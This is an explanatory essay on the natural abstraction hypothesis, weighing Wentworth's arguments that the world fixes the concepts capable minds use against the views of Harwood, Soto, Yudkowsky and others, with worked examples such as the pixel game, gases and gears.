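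Abstractability leads to convergence only with a further premise about the learners, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest two. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables sufficient for those predictions. A system that has to cope with the loss of any single input should also tend to represent them, because they can be recovered from the other inputs. World A illustrates both, since a learner allowed only one number does best with the mean, and losing one cell barely changes the mean. Wentworth and Lorell present these as reasonable expectations, not theorems. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a theorem would have to show that an agent can't succeed at its goals unless it uses the world's own summaries.

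The claims are also linked causally, because people are part of the world that learners have to predict. If enough people chose their partners by star sign, star signs would help predict marriages in distant cities. A commenter made the general point that influential agents can make an arbitrary concept natural by using it, and Wentworth agreed. Human-compatibility can therefore become true of a concept after people adopt it.

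Agreement between people and machines does not by itself establish abstractability or convergence in general. Two learners biased towards the same ten cells agree perfectly in world B, even though no short summary exists there, and their agreement is not evidence of what learners without that bias would learn.

A shared bias can come from data as well as from eyes or rewards. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2024) observed that nearly all sufficiently large models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point, whatever their architecture. This doesn't show how much of the dataset reflects the world and how much reflects the people who compiled it. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems converge on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", filtered through human instruments and theories. In world B, if all existing records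 covered the same ten cells, even a very alien learner trained on those records would agree with everyone else. A test of convergence in general therefore needs learners whose senses, goals and data differ from ours, and a test of abstractability needs measurements of the world itself.

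## The case that the world fixes the concepts capable minds use

Wentworth expects learners to agree on concepts even when their senses, goals and data differ. He argues that the physical world destroys most information before any mind can use it, so minds have little choice about what to track.

### What noise and chaos leave behind

A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out such small effects before they can predictably affect the mouse. *Natural Abstractions* uses this example to explain why different creatures should need similar concepts. A dog chasing the cat and a person calling it in for dinner have other goals, but they would track the same two things. Individual hairs do matter to someone close to the cat, such as a person combing it for fleas.

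The same limit applies to action. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argues that a mind can change distant things only through effects that persist over that distance, so it has to work through the same summaries it uses for prediction. He sets aside systems whose goals concern only a one-centimetre cube around themselves, because they would rarely matter to anyone else.

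Better instruments would recover very little of the lost detail. Wentworth gives a simplified example in which the state of a chaotic system is a single number, and its first ten binary digits depend on one more digit of the starting value at every step. An instrument that measures the starting value to 30 binary digits, or about one part in a billion, allows forecasts of all ten digits for 20 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds only ten more steps.

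The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why anyone should be uncertain if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answered that observers are part of the universe and contain far fewer atoms than the rest of it, so they can't record the state of everything else.

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's year-end review of his research, calls this kind of argument "territory-first", because it describes the physics of a gas and hardly mentions the observer. Wentworth has compared it to the conservation of energy. Even if aliens did physics in a radically different way, their correct predictions would have to respect conservation, at least implicitly. But a mind could respect conservation in every prediction without having a concept of energy. Noise and chaos limit what minds can predict, but a conclusion about how minds think also needs a premise about how much computation thinking takes.

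### The cost of doing without summaries

A mind that doesn't summarize a gas has to track its molecules. The four-litre box has more than 10³² molecular collisions a second. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ collisions a second would need about three million years to simulate one second of gas, and the result would still be wrong because nobody could supply the exact starting positions. The three-number summary gives the pressure at once. Any mind that reasons correctly about gases with little computation will therefore use something equivalent to that summary.

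Correct behaviour alone doesn't guarantee shared structure. On AXRP, Wentworth describes a system that encrypts its inputs and decrypts its outputs. It could behave perfectly even though everything in between looked like noise. He therefore expects shared structure to come from how evolution and training select among equally good solutions. They favour solutions that many different parameter settings would produce, and solutions that keep working when the data change slightly. An encrypted mind would probably do badly on both counts, since a small error can scramble a whole message.

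Filan mentioned the possibly related finding that neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images. This suggests that networks pick up real structure more easily than arbitrary associations, but it doesn't show that two networks would pick up the same structure.

A summary can also be easy to use but very hard to find. A reply to *The Plan* gives the example of subset parity. Imagine 100 switches and a distant lamp that lights only when an odd number of switches in a secret group of 50 are on. One bit, whether that number is odd or even, summarizes everything about the switches that affects the lamp. But if the switches are set at random, a nearly correct guess at the group predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent improves its guesses in small steps, so it gets no signal that it is close and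 would need an exponentially long time to find the group. A learner that solved equations could find it from little more than 100 observations. Two capable learners could therefore end up with different concepts just because they search differently. Wentworth's argument requires such cases to be rare in nature, which seems plausible, but he has not shown it.

### Values and senses select from the set

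Wentworth accepts that minds differ in the concepts they use. A prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would probably never encounter snow, so it would have no concept of it. The alien that watches the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface has no concept of a tree. Indifference, like missing data, can keep a concept out of a mind, but neither changes the concept. People who live with snow may distinguish seventeen kinds of it, but Wentworth expects each kind to be just as definite.

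If this is right, a mind's values and senses determine which abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. Researchers could then specify human concepts without first building a detailed model of human values.

The claim is less secure when a summary is too long for the mind that needs it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post pointed out that the best lossless compression of data is the same whatever you value, but the best lossy compression depends on which errors you mind most.

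The turning gear provides one case that fits Wentworth's picture and one that does not. Suppose that its speed ω and temperature T vary independently and by equal amounts on suitable scales, and that a learner can store only one weighted sum of them. If errors about speed and errors about temperature cause separate harms, the learner does best to store speed alone or temperature alone, whichever matters more. A gradual change in its values then produces an abrupt switch from one concept to the other, which fits Wentworth's picture. But if the learner cares only about wear on a bearing, which depends on aω + bT, it does best to store that mixture, and a bearing with slightly different a and b calls for a slightly different mixture. A learner that could store both numbers would avoid the problem, because it could compute any mixture from them.

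### Whether concepts are separate items

Wentworth's main argument for discreteness starts from how children learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at an apple soon knows what the word means. He explains in AXRP that this is astonishing if the baby starts with no expectations. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images that are a million bits long. A rule for recognising apples classifies each one as apple or not, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. Finding the right rule by brute force would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled images.

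The baby must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates, and each fits one scene in a thousand. The first labelled scene leaves about 100 wrong candidates, and the second will probably eliminate them all. But if the candidates included endless near-copies of "apple", no realistic number of examples could single one out. Wentworth concludes that the space of meanings must be approximately discrete.

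The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Two people could have slightly different concepts of an apple and never notice, because nearly every apple they meet fits both. Quick learning shows that few candidate concepts differ enough to cause misunderstandings, but each of those could still have a continuum of near-copies around it. Quick learning also doesn't show whether the world or the human brain limits the candidates.

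One commenter on his 2021 post expected concepts to vary continuously with a learner's values, methods of thinking, training and senses. The commenter compared this to compressing a picture of a dog to 100 colours with the smallest possible squared error. The best palette depends on the picture, so a slightly browner dog gets slightly different colours.

Wentworth replied with the example of a scatter of points that forms six clusters, in two rows of three. One program might find all six clusters, another only the two rows, another only the three columns, and a poor one a single large cluster. The exact boundaries would vary a little between programs, but he would not expect a continuum of results between six clusters and one.

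The dog picture is more compatible with this reply than it seems. Suppose every pixel has a brightness near either 0.2 or 0.8, and the palette has only two shades. The best shades are the averages of the two groups. Gradually brightening the lighter pixels would move their shade continuously, say from 0.80 to 0.81, but the same pixels would still share it.

However, this works only because there is a gap between the groups. If points are spread evenly around a circle, a program that has to split them in two can do so equally well along any diameter. Whether concepts are discrete therefore depends on how clearly things in the world fall into separate groups. Trees and water bottles clearly do, but it is much harder to say whether examples of fairness or friendship do.

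Concepts can be discrete without having sharp edges. Filan asked about whales, which people once counted as fish. Wentworth answered in AXRP that a whale lies near the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. Grouping whales with fish is more useful for questions about body shape, while grouping them with mammals is more useful for questions about metabolism or genes. We can describe the average fish and the main ways in which fish vary without classifying every borderline animal. He suggests that a better sign of an unnatural concept would be that people who use the word keep confusing one another.

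Charlie Steiner speculated in 2022 that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment, as *Natural Abstractions* reports. The mathematics did not settle the matter, since *Natural Abstractions* found in 2023 that none of the theorems showed any discreteness. It also found that no theorem yet showed that evolution or training leads to shared abstractions in any form. Wentworth largely agreed with both points.

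Progress since then has been partial. According to *The Plan*, the conditions for a natural latent can sometimes pick out the separate components of a summary, such as the individual wires and transistors in a circuit, or particular clusters. The way to find components is to check which parts of the summary are natural latents over different chunks of the system.

Two meshed gears show how this could separate speed from temperature. Every patch of the first gear reveals both its speed ω and its temperature T, and therefore every mixture of them. The second gear also reveals ω, because its teeth have to keep pace, but it may have a different temperature. The oil around the first gear reveals T but gives little information about ω. Comparing the first gear with each neighbour in turn picks out ω and T and excludes their mixtures. This answers the 2023 criticism for systems with suitable neighbours,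 but is not a general proof.

### What the 2025 theorem guarantees about translation

The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell published in 2025 is the most rigorous result in support of Wentworth's position. Another of their examples helps explain it. Alice covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines. She copies it, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends the result to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture, and for someone who knows the green lines, seeing the purple lines in one picture doesn't help predict those in the other. These two properties make the green lines an exact natural latent of the two pictures.

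The theorem guarantees that anyone who can fully account for the connection between the pictures has the information in the green lines, however strangely they think about everything else. Similarly, if an old scientific theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and uses a natural latent to connect them, any later theory that explains the connection must contain the old concept in some form. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive a change of theory.

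The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Both agents assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in the two parts of the world.
- They agree on how to divide the world into those parts.
- Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between the parts.
- A natural latent exists, and the agent whose concept needs translating uses it.

The first assumption is fairly mild, because the agents can disagree about everything else. But an AI system that predicted the two parts better than people do would violate it.

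The second assumption brings back the problem of choosing variables. Wentworth has argued that the world supplies the right division, because things interact directly only with their neighbours. In his view, it would make no sense to use variables that each combine the states of five widely separated patches of space. A co-author of *Natural Abstractions* was not convinced, since physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and these variables depend on all the particles at once. A physicist in the same discussion noted that attempts to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction meet a similar difficulty, and that several researchers working on that problem also rely on locality in space. Locality is a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that it is enough to settle the choice of variables.

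The third and fourth assumptions need to hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. She starts out considering every possible bias equally likely. The two majorities usually match, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias, which fully accounts for the connection between the batches, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Someone more than 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question has about that much uncertainty.

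The theorem applies best to variables that either part almost completely determines. A coin's exact bias doesn't qualify, since 1,000 flips can leave it uncertain by a percentage point or two. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that meets the stricter condition exists too. The proof had a fatal flaw, and they now describe the problem as open.

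Of the three claims, the theorem supports only convergence. It shows that learners who meet the conditions must share certain information, whatever their internal design. It doesn't show that real brains and networks meet the conditions, or that translation would be easy. Wentworth and Lorell write that the question of why minds converge "wasn't the main focus".

The theorem does not show whether abstractability holds. If the 500 cells on the left of world B were exact copies of their partners on the right, the full list of 500 values would be a natural latent, and the theorem would guarantee translation even though no short summary existed. The theorem also does not show whether human-compatibility holds, because it does not determine which natural latents, if any, correspond to words people use.

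### How confident Wentworth is

Wentworth's recent writing is confident about convergence but much more cautious about the theory. The 2025 paper describes convergence as "the default outcome to at least a large extent", citing human language and similarities between neural networks. *The Plan* gives no probability that the hypothesis is true. It calls natural latents a major foothold, possibly the only rigorous one so far, and says the search for the next is wide open. In 2023, *Natural Abstractions* disputed a claim that the core theory was "80% nailed down". That figure now looks too high, because the open problems in the 2025 review include how minds represent abstractions and what form the laws connecting them take.

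One of these problems bears on whether the world or the mind determines our concepts. *The Plan* observes that nearly every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to charts of dependencies, has the same basic form, and asks whether this form suits natural abstractions in general. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that people can't follow many interacting causes at once. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A diagram of the causes would need a vast number of arrows, so nobody draws one. If the commenter is right, the diagrams look alike because the people who draw them have the same limits.

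## The case that learners agree because they are alike

Few critics of the hypothesis deny that learners often end up with the same concepts. They argue instead that people, animals and neural networks agree because they have similar senses, limits and goals, and would stop agreeing if these differed enough. Alfred Harwood defended this view in 2024 in *Abstractions are not Natural*, which attributes convergence "almost entirely" to similarities between the systems themselves.

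### The pixel game

Harwood's main example is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million time steps, the player gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

A program can score all 36 points with two rules for each square, one for when it is white and one for when it is black. That takes 72 rules, none of which uses a category. A program trained under a heavy penalty for length would use only about four rules, which refer to the "top half" and the "bottom half". Both programs play the same game for the same points, but only the one that has to save memory forms concepts.

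Harwood then keeps the penalty and changes the goal. A second player gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the central four-by-four block. This player should form the concepts "rim" and "centre" and have no use for the halves. Knowing that a square is in the top half does not help anyone guess whether it is in the centre, because the centre takes up the same proportion of the top half (8 of 18 squares) as of the whole board (16 of 36). Harwood did not train any players, but it is hard to see what else they would learn.

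The example's weakness is that the board's starting pattern is random. No square carries information about any other, so no summary shorter than the full list of 36 colours could describe the board fully. One commenter observed that if "nature" means the board alone, none of the four concepts is natural, because they all come from the scoring rules.

A small change gives the board some structure. Suppose each half has a hidden colour, chosen at random for each game, and each square has a 90% chance of starting in that colour. A player who can't see any of the board will guess a square's colour correctly half the time. Seeing one other square in the same half raises this to 82%, and seeing all 17 others raises it to about 90%. Squares in the other half don't help. A player who sees only part of the board therefore has a reason to work out each half's hidden colour, whatever the scoring rule.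 But this kind of summary is useful only to a learner with something to predict. Harwood's players see the whole board and never have to predict one square from another, so the second player would still ignore the halves.

The same commenter proposed putting both players on one board. The players want the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the other 18, so each would benefit from predicting the other's flips. A capable enough first player would learn "rim" and "centre" despite having a different goal. This is a good counterexample to the claim that learners need similar goals to learn the same concepts, but it works only because the first player's surroundings now include a player who already uses those concepts.

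### Four conditions, and Wentworth's reply

Harwood concludes that learners will agree only if they are alike in four ways. Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted just one of the four as a strict requirement.

| What learners would have to share | Harwood's example | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | A learner with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue | Not required, but the more the senses differ, the more capable the learners must be |
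| Surroundings | An islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one | Required |
| Limits and selection pressures | A tarantula could not grasp "Bulgaria", even after lectures on Bulgarian history | Not required, if the pressures reward fairly general capabilities and the learner achieves them |
| Goals | Honeybees have a concept of the dance that points to nectar, and people took years of study to understand it | Not required, on the same condition |

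Harwood worries that defenders will blame every disagreement on one of these differences. The hypothesis would then weaken towards what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that learners agree if they are exactly the same in every respect. He also claims that, for any concept that someone names, he could design a learner without it by changing one of the four conditions.

The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because Wentworth does not expect every learner to use every natural abstraction. A learner would count against his view if it used a rival concept to do the same job as "blue", but not if it merely lacked "blue".

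Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood helped prompt the post, suggested measuring how different two learners have to be to form different concepts. Small changes in a learner's goals might barely affect its concepts, and large changes in its concepts might require exponentially different goals. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work on it.

We can try this roughly in the pixel game by starting with the first player's goal and reversing the desired colour of the 18 disputed squares one at a time, in random order. After one reversal, a short program will still use "top half", with one exception. The list of exceptions grows until about the ninth reversal, when "centre" with nine exceptions becomes equally short. The first concept therefore lasts through many reversals before the second replaces it, with no blends in between. But "top half" is a short description only in a programming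 language that numbers the squares row by row. If the language numbered them in a scrambled order, the program would have to list all 18 squares in the top half. Some of the concept's stability therefore comes from the learner, through the language it uses.

Another commenter supported Wentworth on the senses with the example of Tadoma, a method in which deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Deafblind people can use the same concepts as everyone else. The example is good evidence about the senses in particular, because deafblind people's brains and goals are like other people's. But they learn from teachers who already have the concepts, so the example does not show that a learner with only touch and smell would find those concepts without help.

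Wentworth's condition about general capabilities follows from his view that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. On this view, a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them when it needs to. A narrower agent uses a subset, and two narrow agents with similar senses or goals will have more similar subsets. So on Wentworth's account, Harwood's conditions affect agreement between narrow agents, but he rules out a continuum of slightly different concepts even for them.

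Harwood asked whether this would apply to an agent with a very strange goal, such as putting particular atoms in exact positions. Wentworth said it would, because reasoning has to use natural abstractions if it is to be correct without taking too much computation. Other ways of thinking are possible. An agent could simulate the world at the quantum level, but that would take an exponential amount of computation, or it might need exponentially many rounds of training. It could also use concepts that take little computation but don't match the world, and it would then make mistakes.

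This answer brings back part of Harwood's third condition, since it requires all the agents to have limited resources. Every physical agent does, so Wentworth concedes little. But the limits also have to be tight enough to matter, and in a world of 36 squares they often aren't.

### Whether the condition about capability can be tested

Wentworth said that if agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. But his condition is that the agents be "general-purpose". If that means able to use nearly all the natural abstractions, any agent that fails to converge is by definition not general enough, and its failure can't refute the hypothesis.

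The solution is to measure capability without referring to concepts. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues that suggests how to do this. The theorem applies to agents that can see the full state of their environment and choose actions without randomness. If such an agent does well enough at every goal in a broad range of multi-step goals, it must contain a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An experimenter could adapt the theorem's premise by calling an agent general if it passes a large set of tasks fixed in advance.

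The older good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which one commenter recommended to Harwood as background, would be less useful here because, as Nayebi notes, what it counts as a model can be trivial. An agent may succeed at a simple task by always taking the same action, without predicting anything.

An independent measure makes the hypothesis falsifiable. Researchers could train agents with different goals and memory limits, keep the ones that pass on that measure, and check whether their concepts translate easily into one another. If the concepts often don't, Wentworth is wrong about convergence.

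Harwood's players would not qualify for this test, because each pursues only one of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns that a scoring rule could reward. A player that could pursue any of them would have to know what moving and flipping do, but would have no more reason to think in halves than in any other pattern. Because the board is random, two such players would agree about the rules of the game and nothing else.

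The theorem itself only weakly supports Wentworth. An agent could satisfy it with an enormous table of probabilities that contains no summaries. The theorem shows that the agent has certain information, but the convergence claim is about the form in which agents with limited memory store it.

Even if the condition can be tested, it limits the hypothesis, which now predicts little about mice or about networks trained for one narrow task, except that their concepts are discrete. And since general agents may acquire concepts only when they need them, a missing concept is evidence against the hypothesis only if the agent still lacks it after facing a task that needs it.

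### What an observer can track

Martín Soto argued in a 2024 exchange with Wentworth that even pressure is natural only relative to certain questions. We can sort the possible states of a gas by their pressure or by the position of one particular molecule. The pressure gives essentially no information about that position, so it seems useless to someone who cares only about that molecule.

Wentworth replied that observers have little choice about what to track, because chaos soon makes the molecule's position almost impossible to predict with ordinary instruments. From then on, the observer's other information predicts the position no better than pressure, volume and temperature do. The observer can choose only to discard more information. Soto took this to mean, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer after all, because an observer with different senses would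 start with different information and might need a different summary.

His concession was limited, because observers can extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. Soto thought it reasonable to expect general agents to keep adding to the quantities they track until they had much the same set, but wanted quantitative arguments for this. Wentworth argues that agents often find out late what they need, like players in a board game who learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, so the agent needs concepts that would serve many different goals.

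A commenter on Soto's argument objected that the world limits which maps of it work. The commenter suspected that natural concepts pick out the parts of the world with unusually wide effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a centre of America, defined as the point with half the population on each side, lacks such effects, since hardly anything depends on where that point is. Soto replied that the commenter's argument is circular, because whether a variable has wide effects depends on which other variables someone chooses to consider.

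A system with eight equally likely states shows why Soto has a point. There are 35 ways to split the states into two groups of four. Each split gives some information about 16 of the others and none about the remaining 18, so if every split counts equally, none has wider effects than any other.

But the way the system changes over time can single out one of the 35 splits, regardless of what anyone cares about. Suppose that, for one split, the system jumps at every step to a random state within its current group. After one step, the only information left about the starting state is which group it was in. Someone who wants to predict anything about the later state needs to know that group and gains nothing from further detail about the starting state. In a gas, energy plays the same role as the group.

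This answers the charge of circularity well, but the summary still depends on the observer being finite, if perhaps on little else about them. In classical physics, the motion of molecules only looks random because the observer's measurements have limited precision. Soto's more lasting point is that there could be a world where two quite different maps both work well, so the case for convergence has to rest on the details of our world.

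### Choices within physics

Some critics think that even the physics of a gas depends on the observer. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists get a finite count by dividing the possible positions and velocities into small cells, a step called coarse-graining, but classical physics does not fix the size of the cells. Physicists can also calculate a fine-grained entropy from the exact probabilities of all the arrangements, but it stays constant as an isolated gas evolves. Only the coarse-grained entropy increases. The critics conclude that the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, depends on a chosen level of description.

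The size of the cells matters less than this suggests. For a fixed amount of gas, making every cell half as wide adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Differences in entropy stay the same, and so does the temperature, which depends on how entropy changes as energy is added. Energy, volume and the number of molecules don't involve cells.

The choice of large-scale variables is a more serious problem. Suppose a box holds helium-3 on one side of a partition and helium-4, the other stable form of helium, on the other side, at the same temperature and pressure. If someone removes the partition, an observer who tracks only the total energy, volume and number of atoms notices no change. An observer who can tell the two forms apart sees them mix, records an increase in entropy and could in principle have used the mixing to do work. Neither observer makes a wrong prediction about the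 quantities they track. This is observer-dependence of the kind Soto described, but with better instruments the first observer would come to track the second observer's additional variables too.

Critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas of atoms it reflects their average energy of motion, but the radiation inside a hot furnace also has a temperature and contains no atoms. This does little to weaken Wentworth's claim, because a summary has to hold the information that reaches distant things, and it can do that whatever the system is made of.

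A broader objection is that physics uses different theories at different scales, and the transitions between them are often abrupt. Ray optics, for example, predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus. Wave optics predicts a pattern of fringes there, which ray optics cannot describe. If each scale needs its own concepts, the world could still determine a set for each scale, but an observer's size would affect which set it learned first.

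### Convergence without natural concepts

In May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* developed this kind of dependence into a rival hypothesis, modelled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) had very different ancestors, but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depended on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas but look quite different. On this view, different learners similarly arrive at the same concepts under similar pressures, but their agreement may depend on some feature they happen to share.

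According to the post, agreement should grow as learners have more in common. Aliens subject to the same physics should discover arithmetic, geometry and the idea of an object. If they were also about our size and acted in similar surroundings, they should have categories like liquids, containers, paths and tools. We should expect concepts of chairs, money and promises only in aliens who studied the Earth or learned from human data.

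This is consistent with the evidence that learners agree, but *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* denies that agreement between similar learners shows that a concept is a feature of the world rather than of the learners. It treats natural latents as one important cause of convergence among others, but not as a guide to whether agreement will survive a change of architecture or training.

The analogy with evolution can also support Wentworth. Sharks and dolphins look alike because of how water flows, which is a fact about the world. One commenter similarly complained that the post never clearly explains how features of the world could differ from the concepts that many learners under similar pressures use. The post accepts that computation uses resources for every learner. If the nearly universal pressures to predict well and to use little computation are enough to produce agreement, as the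 same commenter argued, the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions.

Universal pressures are not enough to produce agreement in world B, where learners with room for only ten of the 500 values can choose entirely different ones. These pressures lead to agreement only in a world that has a short summary, so learners who agree in any other world must have something more in common.

Experiments will have to show how much more real learners need, and the early evidence is mixed. The post describes image classifiers whose concepts match people's much better when training requires consistent answers at several resolutions. However, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) found that differences in architecture, objective and training data did not explain which features recurred across 162 models.

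Another objection in the comments was that if concepts are clusters of similar things, they depend on how we measure similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids this problem. In the defender's example, points are drawn from two groups and then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible, but you could still recover the two groups by looking for the shortest rule that generates the points.

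That answer works only if some distortions count as simpler than others. A reversible stretch can turn any smooth distribution with two humps into a single bell curve, and someone who saw only the result would have no reason to look for two groups. A second measurement would help more. If the weight and height of some animals both depend on which of two species they belong to, the two measurements will be linked, and reversibly stretching either one cannot remove the link. Wentworth's emphasis on information shared between separate parts therefore answers the objection better than an appeal to clusters does, though someone still has to decide what the parts are.

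The two hypotheses may differ most on moral concepts, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that this difference affects how safely people could hand decisions over to AI systems. One commenter guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably share the human concept of "good". Another argued that moral instincts evolved in primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so human cultures would converge on moral ideas that intelligent insects with a very different social life might not share. One reply was that having an instinct differs from understanding a concept. People understand both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic. An agent could learn what people mean by "good" without wanting to be good, much as a biologist can understand the honeybee's dance without wanting nectar.

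## The case that advanced AI will use concepts people lack

Harwood and Soto doubt that very different learners will agree. Other critics can accept that powerful AI systems will agree with one another, because they expect people to be the exception. On this view, the world may have short summaries and machines may find them, but people use different ones.

### What Yudkowsky accepts and rejects

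Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example was the language model GPT-3. He expected that even if someone could see what its billions of numbers represent, they would find almost nothing that would translate into human thinking.

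In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) took Yudkowsky to "basically" reject the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter, and guessed that this explains most of their disagreements about AI. He gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. For Wentworth, a mind is alien if human concepts take very long to express in its internal language, so an AI might be able to represent a human concept faithfully, but only at extreme length.

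Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more moderate position, that the overlap between human and AI concepts depends on the kind of concept. He expects some overlap in concepts that only help to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind that uses them works.

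Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, so two minds that rank tasks by their own effort will rank them differently even if they agree on every fact about the tasks. He suggests that an AI might have no notion of effort and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart anyway. But he considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

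His comment bears on each of the three claims differently:

- Abstractability: he doesn't dispute it, and the electron example assumes that at least some short descriptions work.
- Human-compatibility: he doesn't discuss it in Wentworth's terms. His view of values is incompatible with the strongest version, in which every human concept is a summary that the environment determines without reference to the human mind.
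- Convergence: he accepts it in part for the natural world, expects it to weaken for concepts about action, and mostly rejects it for reflective concepts. He doesn't say whether AI systems would agree with one another.

Yudkowsky also thought that a larger part of their disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI the goal its builders intend. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed so much about this, because he doesn't expect current training methods to do it reliably either.

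About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to "easy to understand" in another comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept in its own thinking the way people do. But people are part of the AI's environment, and what they find easy affects what they read, buy and say. An AI that models people might therefore need the human version of the concept, though he wasn't confident of this.

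Another commenter made the same argument about values. Knowing the right answer to a problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make, and knowing what people are trying to achieve may make it easier to predict what they will do, even when they fail or describe their goals badly. This is a good reason to expect some representation of human values in any system that predicts people well, but it doesn't show that the representation would be short or match what people would say on reflection.

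### Better predictions, different concepts

One commenter on Wentworth's post went further than Yudkowsky and expected almost no powerful AI to use concepts like ours. The commenter argued that people's concepts produce a certain amount of error, and that a system that needs much less error may have to describe the world differently. The commenter also expected powerful systems to arrive at descriptions similar to each other's but unlike ours, in which case convergence would hold among machines but human-compatibility would fail.

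Such systems could still understand people very well. The commenter compared them to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because it has bad people in it, and that replacing them with good people would fix it. The adult can follow the child's theory and predict what the child will say, but wouldn't use the theory to run a government.

A more precise comparison comes from medicine, where doctors once diagnosed "dropsy", a swelling caused by excess fluid. A modern doctor understands the word but would want to know whether the heart, the kidneys or the liver was failing, because each needs different treatment. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't cover a change like this, because the earlier and modern doctors make different predictions.

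However, greater accuracy doesn't always replace old concepts. Suppose shades of grey are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a learner has to sort them into groups with as little variation as possible within each group. With two groups, the best boundary is at 50. With three, the best boundaries are at about 33 and 67, so a more capable learner with three groups drops the boundary at 50. Now suppose the shades form tight clumps at 10, 20 and 90. Two groups separate 90 from the rest, and a third group separates 10 from 20 while keeping the first boundary.

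Whether a more capable AI would keep human concepts therefore depends partly on whether the things they describe fall into clearly separate groups. Where they do, the AI could keep our concepts and add finer ones. Another commenter observed that the additions would not harm mutual understanding as long as the AI could still describe our concepts fairly briefly. The AI might draw every boundary differently where there are no clear gaps.

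A commenter pointed out a further problem with the extreme version of the view, in which human concepts don't translate at all. The AI couldn't learn from our textbooks, so it would have to rediscover science by experiment, which takes time however fast it thinks.

Good answers in human language don't prove that a system thinks in human concepts. Wentworth described a hypothetical AI, which he doesn't expect to exist, that simulates the world at the quantum level. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points, without ever using the meaning of the questions.

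### Olah's curve

Chris Olah drew a conjectured graph of how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. In his graph, very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Models become easier to understand again near human level, as they acquire clear concepts that people recognise. Beyond that level, they become harder to understand as their concepts become increasingly alien.

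In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Callum McDougall used the shape of this curve to distinguish weaker and stronger versions of the hypothesis. Any bump near human level would mean the hypothesis has some truth, because over that range models get stronger as their concepts become more like ours. In a very strong version, the curve would never fall again for some tasks, because human concepts would be the best available and more complicated ones would add little. McDougall thought this quite unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little relevant knowledge.

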